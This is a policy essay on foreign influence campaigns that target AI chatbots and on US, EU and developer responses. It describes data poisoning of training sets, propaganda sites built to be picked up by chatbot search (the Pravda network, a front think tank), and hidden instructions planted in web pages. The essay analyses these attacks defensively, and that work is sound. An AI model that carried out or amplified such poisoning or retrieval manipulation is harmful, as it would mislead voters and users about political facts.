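On taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an order on "ending federal censorship" that directed the attorney general to investigate the previous administration's conduct, according to AM 920 The Answer's *US cybersecurity agency's future role in elections remains murky*. On 5 February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force on the fourth page of one of 14 memos, NBC Connecticut (2025) reports. The same memo reduced penalties under the foreign agents law, the law through which the public learned of Israel's contract with Brad Parscale's firm.

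CISA put staff who had worked on elections on leave. The State Department closed its office on foreign disinformation in April, and in August the Director of National Intelligence cut back the center Congress created to coordinate the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence. University efforts had already shrunk, with Stanford's team largely disbanding in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional subpoenas.

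The closures were a poor response to the criticism that prompted them. Most of that criticism concerned the handling of Americans' posts, but the closures also ended the FBI unit that focused most clearly on foreign operatives and had just adopted written limits. The administration could have banned switchboarding and kept the lists of foreign accounts.

### What remains in late 2026

Intelligence agencies still track Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts to influence American voters, but they have fewer ways to pass on what they learn. Days before the midterms, CNN reported that federal channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation with industry has weakened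 too. Members of Congress may be better informed than county clerks. Two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees said their access had improved under Jay Clayton, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Private researchers now do more of the public work, as they did with the fake video of James Talarico. AI developers have also taken over part of the platforms' role. OpenAI began publishing reports on covert influence operations in May 2024, when it described five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models. None of the campaigns had attracted much of an audience. Anthropic began publishing similar reports the next year.

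These reports cover people who use a chatbot to write propaganda. The developer can see their accounts, much as Facebook could see fake profiles. The reports do not cover propaganda that a government publishes for the chatbot to read, and developers do not appear to publish regular lists of the sites they have excluded for carrying such propaganda. Outsiders noticed Claude's sudden change before the Latvian election only because they were testing it, and warnings that developers exchange through the Frontier Model Forum would not reach the public. In October, Democratic lawmakers urged both AI developers and platforms to strengthen their safeguards against foreign influence, as *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports.

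### Election systems become critical infrastructure

Election systems offer the closest test of whether designation threatens independence, because state officials in 2017 had the same fear that opponents of an AI designation have now. On 6 January that year, Jeh Johnson, the outgoing Secretary of Homeland Security, designated polling places, voting machines, registration databases and vote-counting systems as critical infrastructure within the existing government facilities sector. Johnson insisted that this did not mean a federal takeover, according to Security Magazine's *Election Systems Now Designated as 'Critical Infrastructure'* (2017).

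Even so, in February the states' chief election officials, through the National Association of Secretaries of State, passed a bipartisan resolution asking the new administration to withdraw the designation. Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026) recounts that they worried about new mandates, reporting requirements and federal involvement in polling places.

For several years the fears did not come true. CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, and its election security chief, Matt Masterson, offered help only on request. States could ask for network scans, exercises and building security assessments. CISA also brought in Microsoft and Facebook to brief officials on foreign interference. By late 2018 all 50 states had joined a new election information-sharing center. Matt Crane, a Colorado county clerk who had worried that CISA would go too far, was so impressed by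 the limits it set for itself that he later worked for it as a contractor.

The partnership depended on the people running it, who changed in 2025. CISA ended about $10 million a year in funding for the elections center and a related center for state and local governments. The elections center now charges for membership, which small counties may not be able to afford. That November, for the first time in years, CISA did not open its Election Day situation room. A spokesman told Votebeat that the agency was still sharing intelligence but had given up work outside its legal authority, which he said included "electioneering and censorship".

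### From helper to suspected threat

Withdrawal of help was only part of the problem. *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026) reports, citing two former officials, that a few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at Homeland Security asked CISA to secretly buy a voting machine, hack it and send the results to the White House. One of the officials feared that the White House would use the findings to reject election results it disliked. The appointees also told CISA not to inform the manufacturer of any flaws, which is normally the purpose of such work. CISA never carried out the request, partly because the staff who could have done so had just lost their jobs.

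Three election technology firms had already told Votebeat that they were sharing less with CISA, and none would speak publicly for fear of reprisal. An agency with a list of weaknesses in election systems can use it to fix them or to cast doubt on a result. An AI developer that told the government about a flaw in its model would run a similar risk if the government later wanted a reason to exclude the company.

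In February 2026 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said that federal authority over elections lay within her department. Legal experts consulted for *Fact-checking Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem on her agency's role in elections* (Sherman, 2026) said that the laws on critical infrastructure give it no such authority. The statute that created CISA tells it to provide help "upon request". Noem's claim suggests that officials can still use the critical infrastructure designation to claim powers they lack.

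Johnson (2026), in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, reports that by the summer several secretaries of state were calling the federal government the greatest threat to their elections. The two he names, in Oregon and Arizona, are Democrats, but Gabriel Sterling, a Georgia Republican who had never much trusted CISA, also told Votebeat that he no longer knew what its goal was. Arizona's office has built an informal network with other states and law enforcement, but its secretary, Adrian Fontes, admits that the network is far weaker than a responsible federal agency would be.

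The strongest federal pressure came through powers other than the infrastructure designation. The Justice Department demanded full voter lists and threatened to prosecute officials who knowingly kept noncitizens on the rolls. The White House fired two members of the commission that sets standards for voting machines. So the designation did not lead to the takeover that states feared in 2017.

But the designation failed to protect them. It gave the states a right to ask for help, but it didn't entitle them to receive any or give them a say over how officials used what the states had shared. Developers would also start from a weaker position, because the Constitution lets states run their own elections and has no comparable provision reserving AI models to the companies that make them. However, a developer could easily replace the free security scans that some counties depend on.

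### Which failures rules could have prevented

Written rules could have prevented much of what went wrong with the platforms. Requiring every tip to name a foreign actor and give evidence of the link would have stopped officials from forwarding Americans' posts. Banning general warnings about themes would have made the *Post* mistake less likely. Publishing the procedure and keeping a log that an inspector could read would have let the public check the charge of censorship years earlier. The FBI also kept in regular contact only with companies around San Francisco and called smaller platforms elsewhere occasionally. A similar habit in AI would leave out lesser-known developers.

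Sharing intelligence creates other problems. A company can't fully check a tip that rests on secret intelligence, so an error about who runs an account or website may go uncorrected. Companies may also feel pressure to follow the FBI's advice because the FBI can investigate them. The Supreme Court observed in *Vullo* that people feel less free to ignore an official who has more direct power over them.

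Rules also can't make an administration use a channel well. Congress could have made the elections center harder to cut by funding it through statute, but it could not have made county clerks trust an agency whose political leaders they suspected of wanting to overturn results.

### Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks their services pose, including risks to elections and public debate, take steps to reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. They must also give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine violators up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

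The act deals with several of the failures in the American system. Platforms must tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal. The public can read summaries of the audits and risk assessments, though the platforms write the assessments themselves and have reason to make the risks look manageable.

The duties have worked better for transparency than for stopping foreign influence. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the far-right candidate who had come first. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok eleven days later, too late to protect that vote. Romanian journalists then reported that a domestic party had paid for part of the campaign, which shows that it can be unclear who was responsible even after a court has acted.

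By contrast, the Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Regulators could prove these violations without judging anyone's opinions.

A vague duty to protect public debate still lets officials pressure platforms. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, published a letter warning Elon Musk about harmful content shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One of the campaigners was the head of GDI, which tests chatbots on Kremlin claims. An American developer might therefore anger its own government by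 adopting European standards.

The act was written for services that host or find other people's material, so it is unclear how it applies to chatbots. It already covers Google Search, where Google's AI Overviews appear. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold for the act's strictest duties, and the Commission began considering whether to apply them to ChatGPT.

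### A forced sale

The United States took a much blunter approach to TikTok. In April 2024 Congress told its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business within about nine months or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. Legislators argued that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users and secretly influence which videos they saw.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because of concerns about data collection. It found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not decide whether fear of manipulated content could justify a forced sale. A federal appeals court had accepted both reasons the month before. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that his colleagues had avoided the question of content, because what one person calls covert manipulation another may call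 editorial discretion. The decision therefore supports government action against foreign manipulation of content less than its outcome suggests.

Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until a sale of TikTok's American business closed in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has also invested in OpenAI, each took 15 percent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. The new company is to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, is an ally of the president. Within days of the sale, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the administration. The company blamed a power failure at a data center, and California's governor announced a review.

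The 2024 law would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, since it applies to apps that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls. It may not cover a Chinese chatbot either, because its definition of a covered app depends on users viewing material that other users post. Such ownership rules can remove a foreign government's control over what an app promotes, but the law did not limit what the new owners, or the administration that approved them, could have the recommendation system promote.

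## Which protections fit which threat, and whether they can be kept apart from control of content

American infrastructure law guards against the "incapacity or destruction" of things the country depends on, but a slanted model still works. The help and duties that come with infrastructure status mostly concern break-ins and system failures, so protection against slant has to come from other tools. Some of these tools require a person to decide which accounts of the world a model may learn from, and if that person works for the government, the government is controlling content through a security program.

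### Five threats and five tools

| Threat | Security standards | Incident reports | Shared intelligence | Data audits | Exclusion lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Main defense | Warn other developers | Reveals attackers' methods | No help | No help |
| Outage | Main defense, with backups | Speed up repairs | Warns of planned attacks | No help | No help |
| Insider tampering | Main defense: vetting, access limits, change logs | Expose the method | Can identify a recruited employee | Can reveal altered files | No help |
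| Poisoned training data | Protect only the developer's own files | Help if the law counts poisoning as an incident | Identifies sites a state secretly runs | Main way to find it | Keep known sites out of the next model |
| Manipulated retrieval | Little help | Record false answers | Identifies new sites quickly | Little help, because search uses live pages | Main defense against known sites |
| **Does it require a judgment about content?** | No | Not for break-ins, but yes for slanted answers | Not on who runs a site, but yes on whether its claims are false | Not to count pages, but yes to choose which to remove | Yes, unless the list goes by ownership or conduct |

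Developers can guard against theft, outages and insider tampering with almost no judgment about content. They can also remove some poisoned data without taking a side in any dispute. For example, nobody has a legitimate reason to plant a hidden phrase that makes a model produce gibberish. Removing an article about Crimea for being slanted is different, because someone has to decide that it is slanted.

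The tools that work against propaganda are therefore the ones that require the most judgment about content. An agency that had all five tools would gain influence over content through a program that Congress had justified by the danger of theft. This is a good reason to put security duties in a separate law and leave exclusion lists to the developers.

### Searching the training data

An audit of training data checks the pages a crawler has collected against a list of suspect sites. To look for the Pravda network, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for addresses listed in the sitemap of the network's English-language site. A sitemap is a directory that a website publishes to guide crawlers. Anyone can repeat such a search without judging what the pages say.

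Searching by address finds only pages that someone has already identified, though. DFRLab could build on a catalog of Pravda pages that the company Check First maintains. An address search also misses copies on other sites, and most of the official Chinese wording that Waight and colleagues found was on such sites. Their method searches for the wording itself, so it catches copies, but it would probably also catch a fact-checker who quotes a false story at length to rebut it. A developer that deleted every match could lose the rebuttals along with the propaganda.

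Public audits can't examine the pages that frontier developers collect with their own crawlers. Congress could require those developers to record how many pages they took from each site and to let an independent auditor search the record. The auditor might report that a training set held 30,000 pages from a covert network and leave the company to decide what to do. Developers would object that rivals could learn from the record where their data comes from and that publishers could use it to sue for copyright infringement, so the auditor would have to keep most of it confidential. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data that names the sites they used most, but a network of several hundred small sites would probably not appear in it. Keeping a searchable record is probably the most useful new duty against data poisoning, because legislators could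 learn whether a campaign had reached recent models without officials gaining a say over what stays in the training data.

### What TildeOpen deleted

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, filtered Russian propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, an openly published model for 34 European languages. Tilde's researchers believe nobody had taken this approach before.

They began by removing whole sites on public and custom blacklists, including outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 clusters using a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

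The reasoning is partly sound. Russians who publicly oppose the war can go to prison for up to 15 years, so the Russian-language web gives a lopsided picture of opinion, and a developer that trains on it reproduces the effects of censorship. But the filter sorted documents by subject, not viewpoint. An exile's essay against the invasion uses many of the same words as a ministry's defense of it, so the filter probably deleted both. *TildeOpen LLM* acknowledges that the model may lack social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums. The filter's benefit is unknown, because the team could not afford to train a second model without it and has not tested the finished model for political bias.

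Governments also influenced these choices. The researchers describe the removal of sanctioned sites as a legal obligation, not an editorial decision. The EU imposed those sanctions in 2022 to stop Russian outlets from broadcasting and distributing their material in Europe, and lawyers could dispute whether training a model counts as distribution. A cautious company will delete the sites anyway, so a list officials drew up for broadcasters now affects what a model learns. An American agency would have trouble imposing such a list. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

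### A list of 191 sites

GDI tested its proposed remedy by applying an exclusion list of 191 sites to Claude's web searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the list did not measurably change what Claude told users. Ten answers agreed with the contested claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to be meaningful in a test of this size. The claims may have reached Claude through sites that were not on the list.

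If so, exclusion still leaves the user reading the claim, but without the link to Sputnik that would have revealed its origin. GDI itself sees no harm in using a hostile state's site when the answer names the source and puts the claim in context.

Someone also has to decide which outlets are state-aligned. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) recommends that each developer keep its own index of these outlets, rank them lower in search, especially when independent sources exist, and label them in citations. FDD considers compiling the index much easier than rating bias, because the compiler can rely on ownership, editorial independence and press freedom, but its own study suggests that it is harder than that. FDD's experts had to assess every source by hand. They classed Al Jazeera, which belongs to a private foundation that Qatar mostly funds, as state-aligned propaganda, but treated Britain's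 publicly funded BBC as independent. Claude did worse when the researchers asked it to sort the sources. It missed Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, and added a Cuban agency that was not among the sources supplied.

The experts' decisions are defensible, but they depend on judgments about editorial independence, and a single entry can have a large effect. Models cited Al Jazeera in answers to 70 percent of FDD's neutral questions about the Gaza war. Israel kept foreign reporters from entering Gaza independently for much of that war, so a model without Al Jazeera would lose one of the few large news organizations with staff there.

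A list of state media based only on state funding would avoid disputes over editorial independence but would group the BBC with RT. Judging editorial independence would separate them, but the result would then depend on the compiler's opinion. Either approach is tolerable when a company compiles the list for its own product, because another company may choose differently and users can switch. If the government required every developer to use a single list, users would have no alternative.

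### More good sources

Alyukov and colleagues traced chatbots' citations of Kremlin sites mainly to gaps in coverage, which suggests adding reliable sources before excluding bad ones. But many reputable publishers restrict AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site wants crawlers to avoid, though crawlers can ignore it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60 percent of reputable news sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay off the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites.

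The publishers block AI crawlers mostly because of money. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* quotes an executive at the *Telegraph*, who complains that AI companies won't pay for articles and don't send readers on to other sites. Only 24 of the 50 big news sites in that analysis allowed the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT while it answers.

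Developers can buy access to news archives. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Small developers can't pay that much, and such deals favor large publishers, while data voids tend to occur around county elections and in small languages. Archives also can't help in the first hours of an invented story, before a journalist has looked into it. Still, buying access is the only defense against propaganda that doesn't require anyone to call a source hostile. Governments can contribute by leaving their own election information open to crawlers.

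### An invented network of local newspapers

Suppose that six weeks before a US governor's election, 60 websites appear with names that sound like local newspapers. They publish 2,400 articles, many of which falsely claim that the challenger plans to close rural hospitals. A university researcher notices a chatbot repeating the story and citing three of the sites.

**Detection.** The researcher finds that someone registered all 60 sites in the same week, put them on the same server and gave them the same template. None names an editor, and all invite AI crawlers. The researcher can establish all this without taking a position on hospitals. A developer that automated the work would need to guard against flagging real newspapers. Suppose its tool catches 95 percent of fake newspapers and wrongly flags 1 percent of real ones. If there are 60 fakes and 6,000 real newspapers, the tool flags 57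 fakes and 60 real papers, so more than half of the sites it flags are real.

**Sharing.** Suppose the FBI has resumed its tips to companies under the written rules of 2024 and holds a payment record linking the server to a contractor for Russian military intelligence. It sends the developers the 60 addresses, describes the evidence in general terms and tells them they don't have to act. It doesn't comment on the hospital story.

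**The developer's decision.** The FBI has said who pays for the sites, but the developer must decide whether that makes them hostile and unfit to use. If so, it can drop them from search the same day and exclude them from the next model's training data. It should not teach the model to reject the claim itself, because a real newspaper might later find evidence for it, such as a memo in which one of the challenger's advisers proposed closing two hospitals.

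In its report, the developer publishes the addresses, its reason and the source of the tip, and gives each site a way to object. One of the 60 sites turns out to be a genuine two-person newspaper that had bought the same cheap template and rented space on the same server. The developer restores it nine days after the vote. The editors could discover the mistake only because the developer had published the report.

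If an American donor had paid for the network, it would have been improper for the FBI to send a tip, but the developer could still have acted on the same signs.

### The same steps when an ally pays

Now suppose that the sites defend an allied government's conduct in a war, and that the government's contractor has disclosed this to the Justice Department. Most of the details come from a real case. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), which draws on an investigation by *The Guardian*, describes a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy that published 124 reports on Israel and the Palestinians between 6 and 14 August 2026. The institute has no address, no named researchers and apparently no legal existence. Nearly every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?"

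The site is easy to detect because a New York production company registered the site as material it distributes for the Israeli government. The Justice Department's public register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act also lists filings for Israel by Clock Tower X, Brad Parscale's firm. A developer could check the register every day, although its staff might have to read the filed documents to find the web addresses. The disclosure is less prominent on the site itself, where Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) found it in a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page.

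The FBI would probably not send a tip about a campaign by an ally. Congress's 2019 definition of "foreign malign influence" covers hostile efforts on behalf of Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and any other country that the Director of National Intelligence adds. Congress and the Director therefore decide which countries count as hostile before anyone looks at a website, and an ally's campaign falls outside the definition unless the Director is willing to name the ally.

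The developer's decision is harder here than in the Russian example. The Hanover reports cite the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International, so a check of individual facts might find little to reject. The slant is in the framing. For example, *The Guardian* counted 20 reports that answered accusations such as genocide or apartheid by noting that no court had issued a final verdict. Filters that favor well-sourced pages may help such material. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Parscale's team built a mock AI platform to test nine websites and found that the platform was most likely to pick up information with solid sources.

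Parscale defends this work as transparent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. He has a point, because anyone can read the contract, under which his firm is judged partly by the "sentiment movement" it produces. A consistent rule would exclude sites that hide who runs them, and would label sites that disclose it and rank them below independent sources. Under that rule, the Pravda network would disappear from search, while Sputnik, the Hanover Institute and an American government broadcaster would appear in the chatbot's answers with their funders' names.

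An American law requiring such labels would have a better chance in court than one requiring exclusion. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let the government classify three Canadian films on nuclear war and acid rain as "political propaganda" because the law did not stop anyone from showing them. Congress replaced that phrase with "informational materials" in 1995. A developer could still argue that a labeling law forced it to speak. Companies could also adopt the labels voluntarily.

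Publishing the decision about the ally may anger both that government and the developer's own. A company that depends on federal contracts will be tempted to leave the decision out of its report, so the report needs an outside reader who can ask why it lists Russian sites but not Israeli ones.

### Limits on what officials may ask

A tip to a developer should give addresses, dates, the evidence about who runs a site and the agency's confidence in it, but should not recommend any action. That would keep out complaints about Americans' posts and warnings about themes. But a company may still treat any list as an order, and an agency can favor allies by choosing which campaigns to report, even if every tip it sends is accurate.

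**A ban on directing answers.** Congress could forbid officials to order, threaten or reward a developer in order to change what its model says about politics or public affairs. The ban would need narrow wording so that it did not block widely accepted rules, such as those against helping users make nerve agents. It would also have to settle whether the government may set political conditions as a customer, as it did in the 2025 order on "woke AI". The ban would be hard to enforce, because a publisher left out of a model's answers would have to show that officials caused the omission, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* failed to show a similar link for social media moderation. The developer would have the evidence but might not want to sue a government that controls its exports. Violations would be easier to prove if officials had to keep written records of every request.

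Agencies and developers could each log every contact about a model's content and publish the log after, say, 90 days. If a request appeared in only one log, someone would have to explain why. The delay would protect ongoing investigations. Officials who expected the public to read their requests would be less likely to apply the private pressure that worries opponents of close ties. But both sides could agree to leave out a phone call, and an agency could classify its log, as the FBI did with its rules on sharing tips.

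An outside overseer with a security clearance could read what the public can't, as the Justice Department's inspector general did with records of the FBI's contacts with platforms. But presidents can remove overseers inside the executive branch. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general and three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, leaving the board without enough members to act. The Government Accountability Office would be safer because it works for Congress, although intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests. Independent researchers can detect changes in a model's answers by questioning it regularly, and they don't need anyone's permission to do so, but they can't see why the answers changed. Congress could use both the Government Accountability Office and independent researchers.

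### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already contains some of these limits. It shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyberattack with each other or with the government. Officials may use what they receive for cybersecurity and for a short list of serious matters, such as preventing deaths or prosecuting espionage and identity theft. They may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, and the act does not authorize them to make federal contracts conditional on sharing. For a developer that sells to the Pentagon, those limits may matter as much as the protection from lawsuits.

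The act also avoids most questions about speech because it defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "not protected by the First Amendment" that may lead to unauthorized interference with an information system. Tampering with a developer's training files clearly qualifies, and planting hidden instructions in a web page probably does. Publishing an ordinary news article that a crawler later collects probably doesn't qualify, whoever paid for it. Developers who exchange lists of propaganda sites therefore can't count on the act's protection.

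Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange warnings, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the law's existing definitions could arguably cover much of what is needed for AI, but he would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation. That change would help developers, as would explicit wording on corrupted training data. Adding propaganda would be a mistake, because it would turn articles into threat indicators under a law Congress wrote for malicious software. A statement from the antitrust agencies like the one they issued in 2014 would be enough for exchanges about covert sites.

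The limits last only as long as the act does, and its future is uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions in spending bills, the latest until 11 December. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to renew it through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The standoff over renewal had by then lasted more than a year (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

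The main obstacle to renewing the act is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. He won't support a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from restricting speech by, in his words, sending the FBI to Twitter and "threatening them". The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the act with CISA, the agency that shares its initials. Peters is right that the act did not authorize the conduct that angers Paul. But the act mainly restricts what officials do with companies' information and has little on pressure over speech, which Paul's amendment would address. A version that banned threats but plainly allowed factual tips about foreign operatives would be a reasonable concession to get the act renewed.

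The uncertainty has done limited damage so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but that doubts about the law may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. That concern applies to AI developers, who are only beginning to share.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Most of these protections depend on a company controlling its model after release. Once a developer publishes the weights, theft of them no longer matters, and the developer can't correct the copies. Its exclusion list doesn't apply to those copies, because whoever runs the model chooses the search tool. For open-weight models, duties about training data have to apply to the developer before release, while duties to label sources in search results make sense only for the company that offers a chatbot to the public. Neither should apply to a person who runs a model on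 a home computer.

DFRLab counts open-weight developers among the most exposed to poisoned archives. They also gain the least from private channels, because warnings shared among a few large companies don't reach them. A public catalog of covert sites, with evidence for each entry, would help every developer that trains on Common Crawl, and each would remain free to ignore it. The sites' operators would read the catalog too and move to new addresses, so it would need constant updating.

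A developer's nationality is a poor guide to how well its models resist another country's propaganda. The Decoder reports that in the Estonian benchmark of Russian narratives, models from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese company Alibaba ranked directly behind Claude, while those of France's Mistral finished in the bottom third. Alibaba's result may not hold on other subjects, since Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models refuse more political requests when the setting is China. Still, a government that cleared models by country of origin would have trusted Mistral over Alibaba, although Alibaba's models did better on questions about Ukraine.

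Designation would do little about foreign developers, because CISA can't inspect a laboratory in Paris or Hangzhou. The EU has more reach because its AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market. Congress could impose security duties on the cloud companies that host foreign models for American customers, and federal agencies can refuse to buy a model whose developer won't explain where its data came from. Keeping Americans from using a foreign chatbot because of the content of its answers would raise the same objection as holding back their mail did in *Lamont*. Independent testers don't need legal power over developers to put the same questions to American, French and Chinese models and publish the answers.
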